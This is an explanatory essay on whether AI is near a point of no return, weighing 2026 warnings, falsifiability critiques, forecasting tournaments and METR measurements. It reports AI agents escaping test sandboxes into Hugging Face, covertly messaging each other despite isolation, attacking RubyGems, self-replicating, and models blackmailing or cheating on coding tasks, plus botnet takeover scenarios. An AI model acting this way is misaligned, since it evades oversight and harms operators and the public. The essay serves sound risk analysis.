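# Is AI Close to a Point of No Return? Testing the Claim and Acting Under Uncertain Timelines

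## What does it mean to say that AI is near a point of no return?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to change how AI development turns out. It may come before any visible disaster. People worried about losing control of AI before there was an AI industry. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. In 2026 some insiders gave timelines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned in September that without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks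 by themselves) could seize the internet within six to twelve months.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary so much that a forecast of AGI means little unless it includes one. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its ability. It changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, which may make progress self-reinforcing. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

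A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Useful timelines spread probability over many years. They imply a hazard rate, which is the chance that AI will reach that level in the next period if it has not done so already. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2027, 20% on 2028 and the rest on later years. If AI does not reach the level in 2027, the hazard rate for 2028 is 25%, because 20 of the remaining 80 percentage points fall in that year. A business-as-usual forecast is a prediction that the near future will resemble the recent past, with no major break.

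The date matters because passing a point of no return removes choices, and with them what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Many think AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model that should produce them. This disagreement makes planning harder, and some turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of a grave harm is no reason to put off guarding against it.

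### Kokotajlo's definition

*The date of AI Takeover*, a short 2020 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that people planning their careers should date AI takeover to the day when those trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might fall years before superhuman AGI is in use, or before the world economy doubles in four years. Kokotajlo was responding to people who expected AI soon and avoided plans whose benefits would come late, because AI might have taken over by then. They pictured a later date, when AI systems hold firm political control, order humans about and monopolise violence. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive late, so the time that matters is when people can still act.

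The argument relies on three examples. In one, a developer has confined a superhuman AGI that nobody knows how to align. Rivals will soon have their own and will release them, because too little time remains to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AGI will be strong enough to oppose the released ones. The conquest could take years, but it became unavoidable when time ran out to persuade the rivals.

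The other two scenarios don't require a superhuman machine. In one, weak, narrow AI systems might spread through the economy while capabilities improve much faster than alignment techniques. So much money would then depend on these systems that political opposition would defeat any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. In the other, AI might become good at persuasion and little else. Factions with more money and data than their opponents would use it to make every subject tribal, and nobody could get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people worried about AI might fall out with each other or get worse at seeking the truth. In both scenarios, society loses the political capacity to act, and no laboratory test would detect this.

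Some readers objected that no such day exists. They argued that influence declines gradually, and that how much remains depends on the remedy. One of them compared the problem to catching a falling ball, which gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. A net that can hold a ball moving at 19.6 metres per second must catch it within two seconds of its release, while a net that can hold twice that speed allows four. By this reasoning, nobody can date the point of no return without specifying the remedy. The same critic thought that a pessimist ought to place most of the loss in the past, some of it at the founding of OpenAI and some in 1960, when Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment.

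Kokotajlo had allowed for part of this, granting in the essay that influence might disappear over several years and that the decline may have begun years ago. Replying to critics, Kokotajlo added that the definition is relative to a particular group and its current influence, so the point of no return comes when most of that remaining influence is gone. This keeps the idea useful for planning but makes any single date approximate. If a group's power to reduce the risk halves every year, it falls to a fifth of today's level after about 2.3 years and to a tenth after about 3.3. Two people who agree on the whole curve can therefore name dates a year apart if one sets the threshold at a fifth and the other at a tenth. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, accordingly describes a transition that has already begun.

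### Four claims under one phrase

A person who warns that AI is near a point of no return may be making any of four claims:

- The capability claim: AI will soon reach some stated level of ability, such as AGI or superintelligence.
- The automation claim: AI will soon do most of the work of AI research.
- The control claim: people will soon be unable to stop or correct AI systems reliably.
- The last-chance claim: the time in which people can still change the outcome will soon run out.

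Only the last-chance claim concerns a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. People move from one claim to another because a familiar story connects them, in which AI becomes capable, automates its own development, escapes control and leaves nobody able to respond. The story may be right, but each claim could be true while the other three are false.

AI could become highly capable without reaching a point of no return. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who likens current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it lacks continual learning. A future system with the same defect might match people at most intellectual work and still fail to carry a research programme through months of disappointing experiments. Human researchers would still be necessary, operators could switch the system off, and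 legislators would have time to act.

AI research could also be automated without AI becoming good at everything else, since the research consists largely of coding and mathematics. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, describes AI as strong in those fields but weak at common sense and at acting in the physical world. Automating the research would not necessarily cause runaway progress. If a shortage of chips limits progress, replacing human researchers with AI would do little to speed it up. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that AI improvement achieved mainly through AI is "slowly arriving", and compared it to compilers and other tools for making better tools.

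The computer scientist Cal Newport, a sceptic, is the best guide to how people could lose control of AI without any great advance in the technology. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the present danger comes from one narrow kind of agent. Its developers give it hacking tools, strip the guardrails from the underlying model, put few or no limits on its actions, and leave it running for days without supervision. Such agents might spread through computer networks faster than anyone could stop them, but engineers could then disconnect machines and rebuild. The episode might even widen the window for action.

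Finally, the last chance to prevent a disaster could pass while AI is still weak and does what its owners want. Kokotajlo's examples of economic dependence and ruined public debate show how society could lose the political means of preventing it, even if AGI were decades away.

The chance that AGI arrives soon can be much higher than the chance that we permanently lose control of it. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to AGI by the end of 2028, a 60% chance to automated AI research if AGI arrives, and a 30% chance to permanent loss of control if both happen. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 14%. These figures are invented, and other routes to disaster would add to the total. But in this example, a listener who takes the 80% for the chance of losing control by this route overstates it by a factor of more than five.

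### What people said in 2026

The boldest statements claimed that the singularity had already happened. In the summer of 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that it had arrived, and a few weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the same view. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more careful in May, placing humanity at the "foothills of the singularity". Definitions of the word vary. The Week explains it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, which is close to the automation claim. Live Science defines it as the point beyond which nobody can predict or control the technology, which also involves the control claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He is right to object, because without a definition nobody can say what evidence would count against their statements.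 Bostrom added that people might cross such a threshold without noticing, just as someone falling into a black hole notices no change on passing the horizon.

The next wave began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon. These are claims about capability and automation. His most quoted line was about an outcome, and it gave no probability. He said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

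Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply quoted in full in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Exactly 10% over ten years, at a constant hazard rate, is a little over 1% a year. That is an enormous risk for any industry to run, though it is compatible with a nearly 90% chance that humanity avoids this outcome during the decade. The estimate also does not establish when the last chance to act would be. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Specialists were already worried about this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling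 with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when the question specified humanity losing control.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, makes the control claim most clearly, though his wording shifted within a week. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay published in Time on 9 September, Bengio (2026) called recent security incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI", which implies that the loss of control was still to come. In the best known of these incidents, in July, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 September, in an interview published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing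 control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that humanity is already "losing control". He also called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms, so he evidently thinks the process can be reversed.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made several claims in one conversation, recorded in October for the Big Technology Podcast episode of 25 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *Listen* (2026) quotes the episode. Asked how near AI is to taking over its own development, Harris said lab employees think it could come "anywhere from 3 to 12 months from now", which is a secondhand version of the automation claim. Later, citing the Hugging Face incident, he made the control claim in the present tense: "We're at that new uncontrollability point". He also said "now would be the time to deescalate", which assumes that the last chance to do so has not passed. The estimate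 of 3 to 12 months applies only to automated research, so a headline that applied it to the end of human control would misreport him.

Explicit last-chance claims are rarer and vaguer. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late" but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Coxon came closer to giving one when he said that colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Yet he was hopeful about agreements to slow the race, and wrote that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs "more viable" (CTech, *Gambling with our lives*). If he was right, human influence over the outcome rose in the summer of 2026, during the same weeks that control over particular systems failed.

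### Denials and motives

People who reject these warnings are also answering different claims. Marcus denies the capability claim, arguing that AI cannot yet do everything an expert can and that no singularity will come this decade. He also denies the control claim, since people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". But he adds that "it's mainly because of greed that we don't". This makes his denial less reassuring, because in Kokotajlo's example of economic dependence the off switch also works, and nobody with the power to use it is willing to.

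Others dispute what the July incidents prove. Crowcroft blamed the Hugging Face breach on incompetent isolation of the test system, a routine task for network engineers. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney called it a gross failure of security governance by OpenAI. The technology executive Robert Szczerba accepts that AI is advancing unusually fast but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control, and concludes that it is not justified to say "we have passed a point of no return". These are good objections to treating the breach as a sign of superintelligence, but they are weaker against the claim about losing control, because developers' carelessness is one way that could happen.

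People can also disagree about dates but agree about what follows. In November, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil about 20%. Both thought civilisation needs a workable plan in either case.

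Critics also say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour incumbents. Crowcroft accuses them of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gives the suspicion some support. Nolan reports a possible valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic. On The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI describes executives' predictions as commands in disguise, which come true if enough people change their plans to fit them. Her example is a forecast that AI will take people's jobs, but a forecast that nobody can stop the AI race would work in the same way.

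A witness with a stake in the matter may still be right, so the charge of self-interest bears on how far a warning should move a listener. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose insiders would sound the alarm with 90% probability if the danger were real and, because alarm is good for business, with 60% probability if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, and a listener who had put the probability of danger at 10% should raise it to about 14%. If false alarms would instead hurt insiders badly, and they would sound the alarm with only 10% probability when the danger was not real, the ratio is 9, and the same listener should move to 50%.

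Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up that equity makes a marketing stunt unlikely in his case, but he could still be sincerely wrong. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of the San Francisco labs amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. But insiders see models before the public does, and Axios thought it reckless to ignore them for that reason, while conceding that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

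## Can such a claim be tested before the event?

A claim is strictly untestable if no possible observation would make it more or less probable. A warning that AI will one day escape human control, with no date and no account of what would happen first, comes close, because it is compatible with any number of years in which nothing happens. Other claims are testable but hard to check before the event. An engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry would not be allowed to drive one across to find out, but can still measure how far the bridge sags under ten tonnes, test samples of the steel, and learn what happened to similar bridges.

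Most warnings about a point of no return resemble the engineer's but are harder to test. On Kokotajlo's definition, the point passes when people lose most of their ability to change the outcome. Whether they have that ability depends on what would happen if they tried, so they might lose it without noticing. Even decades later they could disagree about the date, as historians disagree about when diplomats could last have prevented the First World War. So people have to test the warning's premises, such as those about how capable AI systems are and whether operators manage to correct them when they misbehave.

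### The charge of unfalsifiability

Some critics think the best-known warnings fail even this modest standard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by saying that their own critics expect this work to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training methods like today's will produce AI with preferences very unlike ours, and that once such AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims.

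Barnett and colleagues argue that because companies have already used these training methods on many systems, a sound theory of where the methods lead should yield predictions that people can check now. If it yields predictions only about future superintelligent AI, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable.

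Barnett and colleagues find little in the book that meets this demand. Its main chapter on misalignment relies on a dialogue between two aliens and on stories about an invented company. An online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, and antisemitic outbursts by Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this good conduct because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Their critics answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is a poisoner.

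One good reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member reposted the essay, argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think that AI will at first be too weak to resist correction and that later a single failure will be fatal, so engineers can test their ideas only under the earlier, easier conditions. This view is coherent, but if the behaviour of today's models reveals nothing about the motives of later ones, the six examples in the appendix don't support the theory either.

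Yudkowsky and Soares can escape part of this difficulty. Companies train models to be friendly, so a model with bad motives would chat about as pleasantly as one with good motives, and pleasant chat should hardly change anyone's estimate. Blackmail is more informative because companies train models not to do it. But if blackmail makes the theory more probable, a long series of demanding tests without any blackmail must make it less probable, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of the charge by saying which results would lower their estimate and by how much.

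The same reader objected that a logical argument is evidence too. It is, but only as far as its premises hold, and people can test some of those on existing systems. One premise is that a sharp line separates "before" from "after". Barnett and colleagues deny that such a line exists. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range while developers learn from its failures.

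The events of 2026 offer evidence both for and against that expectation. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public. As of mid-September, RubyGems had not confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's. These failures came to light and did limited damage, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. However, if the reports are right, OpenAI did not correct the problem before its agents did something worse.

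Barnett and colleagues' theory of "human drives" has the same weakness they find in the book. People have done nearly everything, so nearly any misconduct by an AI would fit the theory. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents risked their own test scores on experiments that might help the group. Soldiers make such sacrifices, but so do ants, so the behavior need not reflect a human drive. Another reader pointed out that preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be dangerous too. The joke about cookies works because everyone knows from long experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that could kill everyone.

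The charge is therefore a strong objection to the certainty in the book's title, but a much weaker one to the claim that the danger exists. An estimate near 100% needs a great deal of support, and observing existing systems can't support a theory that predicts nothing about them. But that lack of support doesn't justify an estimate near zero.

### How far a sign should move an estimate

Forecasts deal in probabilities, so outright refutation is too strict a standard for them. Evidence can make a claim more or less likely long before it proves or disproves it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that the point of no return is near, say within three years, and a 70% chance that it is further off. Then a sign appears, such as agents breaking out of a test environment, and this person thinks the sign had an 80% chance of appearing if the point is near.

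How far to move also depends on the chance of seeing the sign if the point is far off, which is easy to forget. If that chance is 50%, then out of 100 imaginable worlds, 24 have the point near and show the sign (30 × 0.8), while 35 have it far off and show the sign anyway (70 × 0.5). The point is therefore near in 24 of the 59 worlds that show the sign, or about 41%. If that chance is only 10%, the sign appears in 7 of the far-off worlds, and the estimate rises to 24 out of 31, or about 77%.

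| Chance of the sign if the point is far off | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 41% | 15% |
| 10% | 8 | 77% | 9% |

A person who would raise an estimate on seeing a sign has to lower it when the sign fails to appear. The last column is therefore a reply to anyone who counts every alarming event as confirmation but dismisses calm months as irrelevant.

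Much of the argument about the Hugging Face attack is in effect about the second figure. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University. Like Crowcroft, he blames the "extremely lax" security of the sandboxes, and he thinks the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. If careless engineering is enough to produce such break-outs, they will happen whether or not a point of no return is near, and the ratio is closer to 1.6 than to 8.

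The independent evaluator METR uncovered details that are harder to blame on weak security. According to Franzen, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Misra's explanation is that OpenAI had rewarded the agents for communicating. OpenAI could test that explanation now by checking its training records.

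Repeated signs add less evidence when they share a cause. Five independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.6, would raise the estimate from 30% to about 82%. But if all five have one cause, such as a single company's weak isolation of its tests, the first sign provides nearly all the information, and the estimate should stay only a little above 41%. The RubyGems attack, the Hugging Face attack and the messages that agents left on a German programmers' wiki all involved agents that researchers attribute to OpenAI. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If so, the signs are partly independent and together provide more evidence than a single sign would.

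### Filling in the blanks

Nobody can assign such probabilities to a claim without knowing what it asserts. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad identifies three things that believers in the singularity hypothesis must assert: that there is a quantity, usually the general intelligence of AI systems; that its growth accelerates over a sustained period; and that the result is a discontinuity, a break in human history that leaves AI far more intelligent than people.

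Each part of the claim must be defined before anyone can test it. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so the word "accelerates" means little, because a score can curve upwards while its logarithm follows a straight line. A quantity with a natural unit is better in this respect, such as the number of hours a skilled human would need for the longest task an AI can finish, though it captures only part of what people mean by intelligence.

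To be testable, a claim about growth must specify the shape of that growth. Suppose some measure of ability starts at 1. On one hypothesis, it doubles every 12 months. On another, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. Both hypotheses predict a value of 2 after a year. After 18 months, the steady one predicts 2.8 and the accelerating one predicts 4, and after 21 months they predict 3.4 and 8. Observers with a good measure could therefore tell them apart in under two years. The accelerating hypothesis also implies infinite ability at 24 months, so its defenders must say what would slow the growth and when. Thorstad expects obstacles to matter early, because good ideas get harder to find and the slowest part of a process holds back the rest.

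The discontinuity needs a threshold, or people will argue for years about whether it has happened. A claim about a point of no return also needs to include a date and the action that people will no longer be able to take.

### Amodei's warning of 12 September

One prominent warning does have a date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that "in 6–12 months" a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" might be able to take over "the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices that obey a remote controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and said it would keep growing "if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails".

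The window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, six to twelve months after that Saturday. It has not opened yet, so the calm of the past three months is not evidence against him. Even a calm window would be only weak evidence. He reports a worry without giving a probability, and a 2% chance of losing the internet would be ample reason to worry. He also writes about what a swarm could do, so if a swarm had the ability in June 2027 and never used it, the warning would have been correct and people might never find out. The warning also covers only a swarm about as misaligned as OpenAI's was, so a window that stayed calm because alignment had improved would not prove him wrong.

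The sentence contains no "unless", and the condition about guardrails applies to the later growth of the damage, not to the date. But the essay calls for a slowdown, so readers tend to supply the missing word. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, did so by reporting that Amodei had warned of devastating consequences within months "otherwise". If readers assume an "unless", a calm year after any new safety measure can look like evidence that the measure worked. News reports also weakened the hedges. Berkowitz wrote that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months", and Franzen wrote "within half a year". Both phrases emphasize the early end of the range. Someone who knows only the headlines may think in March that Amodei was wrong, although the period he gave will have only just begun.

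The vaguest words in the warning are "taking over". Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists about it. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said the more useful question is what "taking over" means "operationally". Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Dhamani considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. The warning could therefore be almost true in September 2026 or almost certainly false for years, depending on what "taking over" means.

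A test therefore needs a numerical threshold, and older botnets help set one. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on botnets, reports that the Mirai malware infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and over 600,000 at its peak. Four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026 had together infected more than three million devices. Criminals built those botnets without swarms of AI agents, so a threshold of three million would be too low.

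The test should also establish who pays for the computing. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm needs models and computing power, which gives defenders "a clear leash". A company can cut off a commercial model, and someone must pay to run an open one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described to ABC News how a swarm might escape these limits by renting or hacking hardware outside its developer's control.

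A version of the claim that could fail might require all of the following by 12 September 2027:

- AI agents acting against the wishes of their developers and operators have controlled at least 30 million devices at one time.
- They have kept at least half of these for 14 days after a national cyber agency began organising their removal.
- The models directing them ran on computers whose owners had not agreed to it.
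- Two national cyber agencies have confirmed these facts.

Thirty million devices is ten times the combined size of the four botnets from March, but still a small part of an internet with billions of devices. Anyone who takes "the entire internet" literally should consider that threshold easy to reach. Amodei wrote about capability, however, and might fairly reject this version because it requires an actual disaster. To test capability, an evaluator could build a sealed network of several thousand machines with ordinary defences, switch off a model's safeguards, and see whether its agents could seize most of the network and hold it for a week in at least three of ten attempts. The claim could also fail this test, which would not require a disaster. Sceptics would object, with some justification, that a replica is much simpler than the real internet.

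Either version still needs a probability. Suppose a worried forecaster gives the first a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. If the takeover happens, the forecaster will have given that outcome 30 times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome only about 1.4 times the probability the forecaster did (99% against 70%). People therefore learn little from even a well-made claim about a rare disaster if the disaster doesn't happen. They learn more from forecasts about earlier and more likely steps.

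A month after the essay, Anthropic made a forecast of this better kind. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the company's projection that small models could copy themselves from device to device on their own by the end of 2026, if they keep improving as they have. "Small" means having at most 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such models could already perform many of the separate steps but could not reliably complete the whole process. The forecast is still hedged and conditional, and "reliably" needs to be defined by a success rate. But it specifies a model size, a task and a date only weeks away, so evaluators can test it. It is also relevant to Lee's leash, because in Anthropic's experiments malicious agents pooled the computing power of cheap devices.

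### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Amodei published the warning to stop it from coming true. Franzen reports that within hours Sam Altman agreed about the need to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's first step, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. If September 2027 passes quietly, Amodei may credit these measures, and his critics may say there was never any danger. A quiet year by itself would be consistent with both explanations.

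An example with invented numbers shows how much companies' response matters. Suppose the chance of a quiet year is 98% if there is no danger, 50% if the danger is real and companies ignore it, and 90% if the danger is real and they act. Someone who starts with a 30% estimate that the danger is real should drop to 18% after a quiet year in which companies did nothing, but only to 28% after one in which they acted.

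In the sequel, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is reasonable, but it calls for more forecasting. A forecaster can give one probability of disaster if companies carry on as they did in the summer of 2026 and another if they adopt the plan. Only one of these forecasts can be checked directly, but critics can examine the difference between them, and a forecaster who has published both cannot choose the convenient one afterwards.

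Comparing groups that took different precautions can also help. After the Y2K computer bug caused little trouble in 2000, sceptics pointed out that countries that had spent little on repairs fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. A similar comparison may be possible with AI if some developers slow down and others do not. Observers could compare how often each group's agents break out of their tests, since near misses are far more common than disasters. Evaluators with employee-like access would be well placed to count these breakouts. Tests with the safeguards switched off are also useful because a real slowdown in capabilities would change their results, whereas better guardrails can prevent a disaster without changing them.

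### An attempt to find decisive tests

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to look for tests that would change each other's minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the project, and the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, came out in 2024.

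The sceptical group had eleven members: nine superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and two specialists in the field. The concerned group consisted of eleven specialists, whom the project found through the effective altruism community and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

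Both groups were forecasting the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. To count as a collapse, world output or the human population would have to stay at a tiny fraction of today's level for at least a million years. Over the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them explained that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This is the problem of self-preventing warnings again, since growing concern about the risk led these participants to lower their estimates of it.

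The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change both sides' views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

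They explain that the figure was bound to be low because people who knew of a question that could be expected to bring them together would already have disagreed less. The starting points also matter. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A sign only 8 times more probable, which took the person in the earlier example from 30% to 77%, would bring this sceptic to about 1%. The 5% is an average over possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still move people a long way, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for such "red and green flags".

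The cruxes weaken the charge that worried people hold an unfalsifiable view. The concerned group said it would worry less if years of further progress passed without these dangerous abilities appearing. The sceptics doubted arguments with many theoretical steps but said real-world demonstrations would sway them. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for much the same kind of evidence.

The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. Both thought that AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking would very likely exist by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But their median estimates of the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually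 changes slowly, while the concerned started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Tests due by 2030 can do little to show which starting point is better.

Later research has not closed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier and larger tournament, with four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments, had also left both sides roughly where they began. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is a journal version of the collaboration. *Why They Disagree* (December 2025) applied an algorithm to arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast and traced the disputes mainly to conflicting causal models and forecasts, and less to moral differences.

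The record so far also does not show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions from that earlier tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. The institute now also runs a standing panel, and for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. This survey did not repeat the months of argument between opponents.

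The 5% figure therefore comes from people who were forecasting in spring 2023, before AI agents could do much. The subject of their crux has since come closer to a practical test. Reuters reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models copied themselves from start to finish in Anthropic's experiments. However, Anthropic used a simplified network and had removed some security measures, so a sceptic who asked in 2023 for a real-world demonstration could fairly say that this was not yet one.

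## What do measurements of AI systems and AI research show?

Researchers can measure how long a task AI can complete, how much it speeds up AI research, and whether developers keep their systems under control, but they cannot directly measure how close AI is to a point of no return.

### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, though METR estimates some lengths. A model then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times,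 and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.8 (an invented value), the 80% horizon is about 2.1 hours.

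Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are also self-contained, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so the horizon does not mean that the model can do half of the work in a professional's day. The right comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

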